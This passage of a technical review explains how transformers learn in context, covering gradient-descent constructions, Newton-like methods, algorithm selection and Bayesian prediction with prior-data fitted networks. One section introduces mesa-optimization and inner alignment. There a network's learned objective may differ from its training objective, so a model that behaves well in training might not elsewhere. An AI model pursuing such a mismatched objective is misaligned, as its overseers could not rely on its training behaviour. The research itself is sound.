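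This interpretation makes gradient descent a less informative explanation. If the learning rate depends on the query, no single updated classifier produces all the model's answers, so there are no task parameters in the usual sense. A single kernel step from zero is also the same calculation as a similarity-weighted vote, as von Oswald and colleagues point out for regression. They argue that the two descriptions describe different calculations only in deeper models, where later layers work on residuals, as layer 2 did in the running example.

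An MLP can also provide nonlinear features. If an MLP transforms each input before linear attention, the attention layer takes its gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of random height and phase. They compared a trained block of this kind with an MLP meta-trained to fit a new wave after one gradient step on its last layer, and the two produced almost the same curves.

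### Taking many steps

Ahn and colleagues prove that L layers with weights of the constructed form take exactly L preconditioned gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear models with two or more layers slightly outperformed one plain gradient step per layer, and that a variant of gradient descent they call GD++ accounted for the difference. In GD++, each layer also changes the inputs, replacing xⱼ with (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ, where the columns of X are the inputs in the context.

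The transformation reduces the spread of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, which measure how steep the loss is in different directions. Gradient descent is slow when these differ greatly, because a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest. In tasks with 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7, a ratio of about 80. The transformation reduces this ratio to about 16 when γ = 0.099, the value in the trained weights. It uses the inputs of the particular context, unlike a fixed preconditioner.

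Theorems about the best deep model are weaker than those for one layer. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues restrict the weights to the constructed form with symmetric matrices and prove that the best pair of steps uses a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they identify only critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero or becomes arbitrarily small. Such points do not necessarily minimize the loss, although the loss there was close to zero in their three-layer experiments.

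A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, which suits an algorithm that repeats one step. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) analysed such models on linear regression, but its bound on the loss was no better than what a single step achieves. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) improved on this by proving that two loops beat one layer and that a number of loops proportional to the logarithm of d makes the loss arbitrarily small. So few loops can suffice because each one shrinks the error by a constant factor, just as each layer halved the gap in the running example. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results and reads them back as input, is another way to repeat a step without adding layers.

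Sharing weights between layers can also change which gradient step is best. In the thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a linear transformer that applies one layer twice to tasks with two inputs. The best preconditioner only rescales the gradient when the context has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the approach to classification, using normalized steps whose length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. In its experiments, looped models trained from scratch on contexts of 60 examples with 20 inputs each reached a lower loss with 10 loops than with 5, and lower still with 20. But the training compared the model's estimate directly with the true task parameters, whereas ordinary meta-training provides only labels. The result therefore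 doesn't show that labels alone would lead to the same algorithm.

### Sequence prediction and mesa-optimization

The experiments so far used contexts built from labelled examples. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained models only to predict the next element of a sequence. The sequences came from simulated dynamical systems. In the simplest of these, a matrix maps each observation to the next. Such a sequence contains its own training set, because each observation is the label for the one before it.

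When the researchers supplied the observations already joined in pairs, a single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly, along with a good starting point, as in MAML. Stacked layers, however, no longer carry out gradient descent in next-token prediction, because the original construction changes all the labels by the same Δw, but each position has access only to earlier positions. In the running example, the first label would fall to 1.8 instead of 1.2, since its update could use only its own example, and the second layer would predict 3.78 instead of 3.6.

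In an alternative construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the early layers multiply the current input by an approximation of (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹, where the columns of S are the earlier inputs. A single gradient step then gives the ridge solution. For the two-point context with λ = 1, this means dividing the query 3 by 5 + 1 to get 0.5, then multiplying by Σxᵢyᵢ = 8 to get 4.0.

Four results suggest that their trained seven-layer softmax transformers use this algorithm. The first layer copied each observation into the next position, forming the pairs. When the observations had enough dimensions, linear attention could replace any one of the later layers with little loss of accuracy. Linear probes, simple decoders fitted to a network's activations, recovered both the next observation and the rescaled input more accurately from deeper layers. Seven steps of the algorithm, tuned for accuracy rather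 than resemblance to the transformers, had nearly the same error as the seven-layer models. Because probes can't show whether the network uses the information they recover, the case depends on all these results together. This evidence is less direct than the match between weights in the one-layer model.

Running such a learned algorithm is called mesa-optimization, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on AI safety. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer, and a trained network that itself runs an optimization algorithm a mesa-optimizer. Safety is a concern because the two optimizers can have different objectives, in which case a network that behaves well in training might not do so elsewhere. Making the learned objective match the intended one is the problem of inner alignment.

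The experiments show that ordinary prediction training can produce an optimizer inside a network without anyone designing it. They also show that this optimizer minimizes the squared error on the current context, whereas the base objective is the error on labels the model has not yet received. Whether a few layers of arithmetic count as an "optimizer" is partly a matter of definition. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning without training* that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient descent on some loss, so the description is informative here only because the loss is recognisable and fits the task.

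Von Oswald and colleagues found a harmless example of a learned objective that persists where it doesn't fit. They gave the sequence models ordinary regression tasks, with inputs and labels alternating. The models improved as examples accumulated, although they had never trained on such tasks. But they still paired every element with the next, so they also used each label to predict the next input. These spurious pairs made the predictions worse than necessary and caused the error to rise briefly before it fell.

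The learned objective concerns only prediction, and the model that the transformer fits exists only in the activations for one sequence, so the findings don't bear on whether AI systems acquire goals in a broader sense. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their explanation to the synthetic settings they studied, and researchers dispute whether language models trained on text learn this way.

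## Other learning rules that transformers can express and acquire

Gradient descent is one of many learning rules that a transformer might apply to its context. Researchers can look for others by training transformers on tasks for which statisticians already have a good method, and comparing the transformer's predictions with that method's. If the predictions clearly differ, the transformer isn't using that method, though matching predictions don't reveal the steps inside the network.

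### Matching known estimators

Garg and colleagues, whose transformer came close to least squares on linear functions, trained a separate transformer on each of three harder families of functions with 20 inputs.

In the first family, only three of the 20 coefficients differed from zero. Unlike least squares, Lasso makes use of this by penalizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them exactly to zero. If the penalty is |w| and the loss is half the summed squared error, the Lasso slope for the running example is (8 − 1)/5 = 1.4. It would be zero if Σxᵢyᵢ lay between −1 and 1, whereas ridge regression would only make the slope smaller. The transformer nearly matched Lasso, which generally has no closed-form solution and needs an iterative solver.

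The second family consisted of decision trees that check the signs of four inputs in turn and return one of 16 values. With 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.31 for standard tree-learning methods, even when these received only the signs of the inputs. The transformer had an advantage because its training tasks all came from the same tree generator, while the standard methods are general-purpose. Nobody knows the best estimator for this family, so it is unclear how much further the error could fall.

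The third family was neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. The transformer did about as well on these as a network of the same design trained with Adam on the examples in the context. It could also learn linear functions, which it had never trained on, though it needed more examples than least squares and about as many as the network trained with Adam.

Tests on unfamiliar contexts narrow down which rule the transformer trained on linear functions had learned. When all the example inputs had the same pattern of signs and the query almost always had a different one, the error was only 0.004 with 40 examples. A method that averages the labels of nearby examples would have done much worse. When Garg and colleagues added noise to the labels, the transformer still followed least squares, including the characteristic peak in error when there are about as many examples as input dimensions.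 Ridge regression would have been more accurate, but the training tasks had no noise, so training did not favor it.

### Effects of noise and model size

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) varied the noise during training and compared transformers with several standard methods. It measured the distances between their predictions and between the weight vectors those predictions implied. On noiseless tasks with eight inputs, a 16-layer model was very close to least squares and much further from nearest neighbours or a single gradient step. When there were fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the context perfectly, and the transformer's predictions followed the shortest of them, which is also the usual choice in least squares.

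The models trained on noisy labels behaved like ridge regression. The penalty that best described each model was the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which is the ratio that makes ridge regression equal to the posterior mean. So the learned rule depends on the training tasks, and the network can learn the right penalty without anyone specifying it.

The best match also depended on model size. On noiseless tasks, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Ridge regression isn't the best method for noiseless tasks, so the two- to four-layer models presumably resembled it because they were limited in computation. They may not have been running ridge regression, since gradient descent that stops early also gives slopes that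 are too small. On the running example, two gradient steps give 1.2 and ridge regression gives 1.33. The comparison didn't include several gradient steps on the whole context.

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to recover two quantities from the layers of models for tasks with four inputs. These were the vector XᵀY, which is Σxᵢyᵢ = 8 in the running example, and the least-squares weights, which are 1.6 there. XᵀY became recoverable at around layer 7 and the weights at around layer 12, the order in which one would expect an algorithm to compute them. The probes recovered little from the input layer. They were also much worse at recovering XᵀY from a control model, which had nothing to learn from the context because its tasks all had the same weights.

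The probes were small nonlinear networks because linear ones were less accurate. The trained models therefore store these quantities in a form that is harder to decode linearly than in the constructions. The result also doesn't show which algorithm the models use, since gradient descent, ridge regression and faster methods all use XᵀY.

### Second-order methods

A second-order method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For linear regression the curvature is S = XᵀX, or Σxᵢ² = 5 in the running example, and the least-squares solution is S⁻¹XᵀY. Iterative Newton approximates the inverse by repeating

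Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

and then estimates the weights as MₖXᵀY. From M₀ = 0.1, the running example gives:

| Iteration | M | Slope | Prediction at x = 3 | Gradient steps of size 0.1 for the same slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.594 | 4.78 | 8 |

Each gradient step halves the remaining error, but a Newton iteration squares the error, measured as a fraction of the correct slope, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. The number of gradient steps needed to match Newton's method therefore doubles with each iteration.

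Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this difference to test what the layers of a trained transformer do. They trained a 12-layer softmax model on the linear functions of Garg and colleagues, then fitted a new linear readout to each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer improved the predictions by about as much as three Newton iterations. The equivalent number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps.

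Inputs with very unequal variances are a harder test. Fu and colleagues gave half the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and chose the directions at random for each context so that no fixed preconditioner would help. The transformer still performed like Newton's method after 21 iterations, the same number as with equal variances. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, far more than 12 layers could carry out at one step per layer.

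These results are evidence against plain gradient descent in deep softmax models, but they don't show which algorithm the models use instead. BFGS, which also estimates curvature, matched the layers in the same linear way, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run Iterative Newton at one iteration per layer, but the trained layers progressed about three times as fast, so they must work differently from this construction. Second-order methods also aren't sharply separate from gradient descent. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent reaches second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly, and GD++, the variant that matched deep linear models, also uses the curvature of each context.

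*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) offers more direct evidence for linear attention. Its models learned to fill in missing entries of a matrix, a task that becomes linear regression when only the query's label is missing. After pruning, the products of the trained weight matrices were almost diagonal, and the computation reduced to a two-line update rule with no free parameters. The rule reproduced the models' activations layer by layer, and the same rule emerged when training limited computation or split the data between machines.

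### Building other algorithms

Since training can find something faster than gradient descent, it is worth asking what else the architecture allows. Akyürek and colleagues constructed ridge regression from simple operations that one layer can perform: copying, multiplying, dividing and adding parts of the residual stream. Inverting a matrix would be difficult with these, but the Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse one example at a time. With a single input, the update is

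P′ = P − (Px)² / (1 + Px²)

P starts at 1, the inverse of the penalty. The example at x = 1 reduces it to 1/2, and the one at x = 2 reduces it to 1/6. Multiplying this final P by Σxᵢyᵢ = 8 gives the ridge slope of 8/6.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, cover many more methods with one technique. If a model predicts from w·x, the gradient of its loss has the form

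Σᵢ s(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) xᵢ

where s is the derivative of the loss on one example. For squared error, s is the ordinary error w·xᵢ − yᵢ. For logistic regression, which turns w·xᵢ into the probability that the label is 1, s is that probability minus yᵢ and therefore a curved function of w·xᵢ. Bai and colleagues replace the softmax with a ReLU. Each head can then contribute one bent line, and several heads together approximate the curve. This makes gradient descent possible for generalized linear models, the class that includes logistic regression.

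Ridge regression needs only an extra term that shrinks w at each step. For Lasso, an MLP moves every coefficient a fixed distance towards zero after each gradient step, and sets to zero any that would cross it. In the running example, the first gradient step, with step size 0.1, raises the slope from 0 to 0.8, and the MLP reduces it to 0.7. With repeated updates, the slope converges to 1.4.

Bai and colleagues also construct gradient descent on two-layer networks, but in that case gradient descent may itself end at a poor solution. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, avoid the difficulty by choosing nonlinear features in advance. They consider classes of functions that satisfy a smoothness condition, a bound on the Fourier transform of the gradient. For each class, one set of features is enough to write every function approximately as a linear combination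 with small coefficients. A transformer can compute the features and fit the coefficients to the context by a form of Lasso, which has no poor local solutions. Up to constants and logarithms, its mean squared error is at most

√(1/n) + m/L + (log K)/m

for n examples, m features and L layers, where K measures the size of the function class. More features reduce the last term, but the middle term increases unless the number of layers grows at least as fast as the number of features. The first term depends only on the context, and halving it takes four times as many examples.

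In that approach, as in the earlier experiments with sine waves, attention only has to fit a linear model to features. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, show that attention can build the features as well. Their ReLU attention layers use position encodings to pick out particular entries and multiply them, which produces the powers x, x², x³ and so on without error. A layer of linear attention then computes

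( (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ v(xᵢ) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ v(x)

where v(x) is the list of powers and Σ is the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the input distribution. This is one preconditioned gradient step from zero on the new features. Since Σ is part of the trained weights, the method depends on the test inputs having the same distribution as the training inputs. In experiments with polynomials of degree 4, a standard softmax model was about as accurate as one built to the theory, while a model with only linear attention improved more slowly as the context grew.

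Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, extend the question from statistical methods to meta-learners. They consider gradient-based learners such as MAML, amortization-based learners such as the conditional neural process (the explicit kind, in the terms of Mittal and colleagues), and metric-based learners. Metric-based learners compare the query with each example, as matching networks do, or with the average example of each class, as prototypical networks do. The theorem states that for any learner g of these kinds, with any weights θ, there is a transformer with a finite number of layers and suitable weights θ_M such that

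g_M(x, D; θ_M) = g(x, D; θ)

for all contexts and queries. To imitate a prototypical network, for example, one layer subtracts a class average from the query, an MLP measures the length of the difference and stores it, and a third layer restores the query before the next class.

The proof assumes a fixed number of classes, labels encoded as perpendicular vectors, and attention weights that are divided by the sum of their absolute values instead of passed through a softmax. It relies on earlier work, including that of Bai and colleagues, for the gradient-based case. The equality is also slightly too strong, because some steps use MLPs that can approximate a function to any desired accuracy but not compute it exactly.

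The constructions vary in the kind of attention they use and in how large the network must be:

| Source | Algorithm | Attention | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | one ridge update | softmax | fixed number of layers, width proportional to d² for d inputs |
| Fu and colleagues | k Newton iterations | ReLU | k + 8 layers, width proportional to d |
| Bai and colleagues | L gradient steps | ReLU | L + 1 layers |
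| Wu and colleagues | prototypical network, C classes | normalised, no softmax | 3C − 1 layers |
| Hsu and colleagues | polynomial regression, degree p | ReLU, then linear | layers proportional to log p, heads proportional to pn |

These sizes are upper bounds, and trained networks often need less. Akyürek and colleagues' models behaved like ridge regression with a width of 16 when the input dimension d was 8 and a width of 32 when d was 16, which suggests that the required width grows in proportion to d rather than d². Hsu and colleagues obtained similar results with four heads, whatever the context length.

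A transformer can also be programmed through its input, which specifies the algorithm to run. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) describes transformers with hand-set weights that simulate a simple computer when run in a loop. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), one fixed transformer imitates a range of neural networks whose weights appear in the prompt. *DeepThink* (2026) describes a result by Hu and colleagues for softmax attention, in which one model with fixed weights approximates any algorithm from a finite library, depending on the prompt. The prompts in these constructions encode the algorithm. When the context contains only labelled examples, the network must either use the same rule for every task or work out from the examples which rule to use.

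### Choosing an algorithm in context

Bai and colleagues construct two mechanisms that let a transformer choose a learning algorithm based on the context. In the first, post-ICL validation, the transformer fits several candidate models to part of the context and uses the one with the lowest error on the rest. For example, least squares and ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5, fitted to the first point of the running example, have slopes of 2 and 1.33. They predict 4 and 2.67 at the second point, where the label is 3, so the mechanism would choose ridge regression. In the second, pre-ICL testing, the transformer computes a simple statistic before fitting anything. If all the labels are 0 or 1, for example, it can switch from linear to logistic regression.

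They then trained a standard transformer on linear tasks with two noise levels, a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The best ridge penalty is different for each, and the context doesn't include the noise level. With 20 examples, the single model came close to the best possible error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any one penalty. Models trained on only one noise level were nearly optimal at that level but not at the other.

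This shows that a trained transformer can adapt its rule to the context, but not that it fits several models and picks the best. It might instead estimate the noise and adjust the shrinkage continuously, or combine several predictions. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that combines predictions, based on the Weighted Majority algorithm. The algorithm predicts by a weighted vote among "experts" and multiplies an expert's weight by a constant after every correct prediction. The transformer stores the logarithms of the weights in one vector, and the exponential in the softmax turns them back into weights. If the constant is 2, and one expert has been right three times and another once, their weights are 8 and 2, so the first gets 80% of the vote between them.

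Wu and colleagues tested whether trained transformers perform selection. They generated three types of classification task, each with a known best learner. In the first, a point's label depended on its similarity to randomly labelled examples, which suits a matching network. In the second, it depended on the nearest of several hidden centres, which suits a prototypical network. In the third, it depended on the point's position relative to the centre of all the inputs, which suits a conditional neural process because it can estimate that centre by averaging. For a fair comparison, they gave these learners trainable layers and meta-trained them on the same tasks as the transformer.

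When all the training tasks were of one type, the transformer was almost as accurate on new tasks as the best learner for that type, and it drew nearly the same boundaries between classes. When the training set mixed the three types, no specialised learner did well on all of them. On each type, the transformer came close to a specialist trained on that type alone, and its boundaries again matched the specialist's.

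A transformer that identified the task type and applied the corresponding learner would explain the results so far. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the model trained on the mixture a new type of task, in which the label depended only on whether a point lay within some distance r of the origin. None of the three learners can do better than chance on this task, however many examples there are. The transformer's accuracy rose with the number of examples but stayed below the optimum. In a last test, Wu and colleagues used the familiar task types but shifted the distribution of the inputs. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, whereas an ideal selector would still have applied the right learner. They conclude that the transformer had fitted a rule to its training distribution and was not selecting a known algorithm.

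The experiment with distances is good evidence that the transformer isn't selecting from just these three learners. It could still be selecting from a larger set, or applying a familiar learner to different features. For instance, if an MLP replaced each point with its distance from the origin, a prototypical network could solve the new tasks by comparing average distances.

The effect of shifted inputs is weaker evidence, because a network can implement a known algorithm in a way that works only for its training inputs. Zhang and colleagues studied a linear layer that took a gradient step, but its predictions failed when the inputs were rescaled. A trained selector could fail on shifted inputs for the same reason.

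The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bai and colleagues prove that selection is possible and observe that a trained model adapts to the noise level. Wu and colleagues show that a trained model behaves in ways that selection from a short list of textbook methods can't explain. Bai and colleagues test regression with two noise levels, while Wu and colleagues test classification, and neither paper identifies the mechanism inside the trained network.

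Wu and colleagues also conclude that if the learned rule fits its training distribution as an ordinary network fits its training data, then remedies for ordinary networks should work on the rule too, with whole tasks in place of examples. They tested this on linear regression tasks grouped into domains, each with its own distribution of coefficients. They used MAML to train a transformer so that fine-tuning on a few tasks from a new domain would work well. It beat a normally trained transformer that received the same fine-tuning. The advantage was largest with 64 tasks and only marginal with 1,024.

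## The trained predictor as an approximation to Bayesian inference

Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers trained on noisy linear tasks learned the ridge penalty that gives the posterior mean, although nobody had specified it. A general result explains why. For every context and query, meta-training has a single best output, the Bayesian forecast for the label. This forecast is the posterior predictive distribution,

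p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

where t stands for a task. It averages the label distributions of all tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability given the context.

### Why the Bayesian forecast minimises the loss

Suppose the network outputs a probability distribution q over labels, and its loss is −log q(y) for the true label y. This is the log loss. Averaged over tasks, contexts and queries, it equals

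E [ Σ_y p(y | x, D) · (−log q(y | x, D)) ]

where E averages over x and D. The network never receives the task's identity, so for a given x and D the labels that occur in training follow p(y | x, D). Writing p and q for the two distributions, the inner sum exceeds its value at q = p by

Σ p log(p/q) ≥ Σ (p − q) = 0

The inequality follows from log a ≤ a − 1, with a = q/p, and is an equality only if q = p for every label. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the forecast and the posterior predictive distribution. A network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by outputting the posterior predictive distribution. For continuous labels, integrals replace the sums.

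*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for sequence prediction in general. It describes the training data as "Bayes-filtered". Among training sequences that begin with a given context, tasks that tend to produce that context are over-represented, in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. The labels that come next are therefore samples from the posterior predictive distribution, and the network only has to fit them, without anyone computing a posterior.

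In the running example, the posterior for the slope w is normal with mean 8/6 and variance 1/6. The label at x = 3 is 3w plus noise of variance 1, so its forecast has mean 3 × 8/6 = 4 and variance 9 × 1/6 + 1 = 2.5. The table compares this forecast with two that account for the noise but treat the estimated slope as exact.

| Forecast at x = 3 | Slope used | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| N(4, 2.5) | all slopes, weighted by the posterior | 1.88 |
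| N(4, 1) | ridge slope only | 2.17 |
| N(4.8, 1) | least-squares slope only | 2.49 |

A network trained with squared loss outputs one number instead of a distribution. The number that minimizes the expected loss is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, which is 4 in this example.

The proof concerns the minimum of the expected loss. A real network reaches this minimum only if some setting of its weights represents the forecast and training finds it. The proof also does not cover contexts that the training tasks cannot produce.

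Ortega and colleagues illustrate the result with coins of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. After a run of tosses, the correct probability that the next toss is heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so only the numbers of heads and tails matter, not their order. They trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed nearly the same lattice as the counts, and different orders of the same tosses led to the same place. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that recurrent networks also learned to behave in a way virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian optimum.

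### Prior-data fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned the argument into a practical method called prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). The method needs the prior only as a program that samples tasks. It meta-trains a transformer with the log loss on datasets from this program, then gives the transformer a real dataset as context.

A PFN needs only samples from its prior, so any simulator can serve as the prior. Standard methods of approximate Bayesian inference require more than samples. For example, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the posterior by a kind of random walk, needs a formula proportional to the posterior density and has to run again for each dataset. A PFN goes directly from the dataset to the forecast without producing a posterior over tasks, which makes it an example of implicit amortization.

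Müller and colleagues left out position encodings, so the order of the examples has no effect on the prediction. For numerical labels, the network approximates the forecast as a bar chart, with a probability for each of many intervals.

"Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference" tested prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A simple example is the set of lines through the origin with a normally distributed slope. Exact predictions can be calculated for Gaussian processes with a formula, and the PFN's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to them. In tests with up to 2,000 examples, the match improved as the PFN was trained on more datasets.

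If settings such as the smoothness of the functions are also uncertain, no exact formula exists for the correct forecast. The loss can still rank methods, because it equals the average KL divergence from the correct forecast plus a constant that is the same for every method. The PFN had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was over 200 times faster than the quicker one. TabPFN-3 applies the same approach to tables.

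### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

A finite network trained on finite data only approximates the Bayesian forecast. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse the size of the error for squared loss. Let M be the network's prediction, B the posterior mean and f(x) the noiseless value of the true function at the query. Then

E[(M − f(x))²] = E[(M − B)²] + E[Var(f(x) | D)]

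The cross term disappears because f(x) − B averages to zero for any given context. Wakayama and Suzuki call the first term on the right the Bayes gap and the second the posterior variance.

In the running example, the posterior variance of the line's height at x = 3 is 9/6 = 1.5, whatever the network predicts. The squared distance from the posterior mean of 4 is 0.64 for least squares and 2.56 for a single gradient step of size 0.1. Better training can reduce the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which shrinks only with more examples in the context. Mahankali and colleagues used a special case of this split when they rewrote the loss of a linear layer as a constant plus the layer's distance from ridge regression.

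For a simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected Bayes gap is at most of order

m^(−2α/(d+1)) + m/(pN) + 1/N

ignoring logarithms. Here N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, d the number of inputs, m the number of features the network computes from an example, and α a measure between 0 and 1 of how smoothly the Bayesian prediction depends on the context. The first term is the error from having too few features to represent the Bayesian predictor. The second is the error from estimating those features from pN training examples. Adding features lowers the first term and raises the second.

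The last term depends only on the number of prompts. Each prompt contains only one task, so longer prompts can't fully make up for too few tasks. With the best choice of m, the first two terms together shrink as (pN)^(−2α/(d+1+2α)). For five inputs and α = 1, the exponent is −1/4, so halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as much data.

The theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training prompts, but it doesn't show that gradient-based training does so. In experiments with GPT-2-style models on a mixture of two task types, the Bayes gap generally fell as either N or p increased. A formula with terms in pN and N explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas based on N or p alone explained 3% or less. Wakayama and Suzuki take this as support for the general form of the bound, but not for its exact exponents.

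The simplified model in the theorem uses uniform attention, which gives every example equal weight, so it is essentially a conditional neural process. Equal weighting suits independently drawn examples in one respect, since their order carries no information and the Bayesian prediction ignores it. But the attention weights can't depend on how well an example matches the query, so the model excludes the products of keys and attention queries that the gradient-descent constructions rely on. It also excludes softmax attention, whose weights depend on the whole prompt and so make the set of functions the network can compute harder to bound.

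However, the split into two terms holds for any architecture, and so does the theory's account of training on several types of task.

### Identifying the type of task

Suppose each task belongs to one of T types, such as linear functions or functions of some transformed input. At first, the Bayesian predictor is uncertain about both the type and which function of that type generated the context. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, under certain assumptions, the uncertainty about the type disappears exponentially fast.

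Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a wrong type against the true one by

(probability of the new label under the wrong type) / (probability under the true type)

after each example. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a sum with one term per example. The theorem assumes that each term is, on average, at most −D for some fixed D > 0, whatever the earlier examples were. It also assumes that extreme values are rare enough for occasional misleading examples not to outweigh the trend. If D = 2, five examples lower the logarithm of the odds by at least 10 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The resulting bound on the extra error grows in proportion to T, so the number of examples needed to keep it small grows only with the logarithm of T.

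Uncertainty about the function within its type falls more slowly. For lines through the origin, the posterior variance of the slope is 1/(1 + Σxᵢ²), which falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

Assuming a fixed D excludes cases where one type contains another, as quadratics contain lines. If the true function is a line, the quadratic type's estimate of the curvature gradually approaches zero, and it predicts almost as well as the linear type. New examples then provide less and less evidence about the type, so the odds no longer fall exponentially.

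In one experiment, Wakayama and Suzuki compared a transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors on a mixture of three types of five-input regression task. One of the Bayesian predictors was given the task type. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Examples | Posterior probability of wrong types | Transformer | Bayes, type unknown | Bayes, type known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
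| 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.814 | 1.738 | 1.136 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9.3% | 3.291 | 2.908 | 2.364 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.54% | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

Five examples are nearly always enough to identify the type. At the lower noise level, though, the Bayesian predictor's error is still eight times larger when it isn't given the type, presumably because the rare misidentifications lead to very bad predictions. The transformer roughly matched the Bayesian predictor that wasn't given the type. With five examples, its error was 43% higher than that predictor's at the lower noise level and 7% higher at the higher one.

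### Tests where the exact answer is known

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes that a good average loss isn't enough to establish Bayesian behaviour. Two predictors can have similar average losses and still disagree on individual contexts. A more informative test compares predictions one context at a time, on tasks where the correct posterior can be computed.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, ran such a test on linear functions of ten inputs. In half of the tasks the first coefficient was 3, and in the other half it was −3. The remaining coefficients were standard normal. The exact Bayesian prediction is

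β₁M₁ + β₂M₂

where M₁ and M₂ are the posterior means for the two halves and β₁ and β₂ are their posterior probabilities. For instance, if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the means are 4 and −2, the prediction is 3.4. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of this formula for every number of examples, including small numbers, where the two halves are hard to tell apart. The weight vectors implied by its predictions matched too.

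Panwar and colleagues conclude that the transformer doesn't need to identify the type of task before solving it, because the formula does both at once. But their evidence concerns only outputs, and a network could make the same predictions by computing the two means and their probabilities separately.

The Bayesian account has also been used to explain why a transformer might prefer simple functions. In one set of experiments, the functions were sums of sine and cosine waves with frequencies from 1 to 10. A transformer trained on all frequencies equally showed no preference among them. Another was trained on a mixture of task types, each with a different maximum frequency, so low frequencies appeared in more types than high ones. Given only a few examples, this model favoured low frequencies, which make simpler functions. Training that favoured high frequencies produced the opposite bias.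 This is good evidence that the preference came from the training tasks rather than the architecture.

More recent tests make it harder for a network to pass without approximating Bayesian inference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes "wind tunnel" tasks, which have exact posteriors but too many hypotheses for a network to memorise. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator on tasks where the estimator itself makes sizeable errors. The transformer stayed very close to the estimator, and this can't simply be because both were nearly perfect.

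### Reading out the implicit prior and posterior

Different posteriors can produce the same point predictions. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown coefficients and one observation, a label of 1 at the input (1, 1). A normal prior and a prior that puts extra probability near zero both lead to a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5). Both therefore predict 0 at the input (1, −1), but the forecast distribution there has one peak under the normal prior and two under the other.

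Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, recovers an approximate prior and posterior from a model's own forecasts. Fortini and Petrone developed it for Bayesian statistics. It works as follows for regression:

1. Give the model a context and a randomly drawn query.
2. Sample a label from the model's forecast and add the new pair to the context.
3. Repeat this many times, then fit a line to the whole sequence by least squares.
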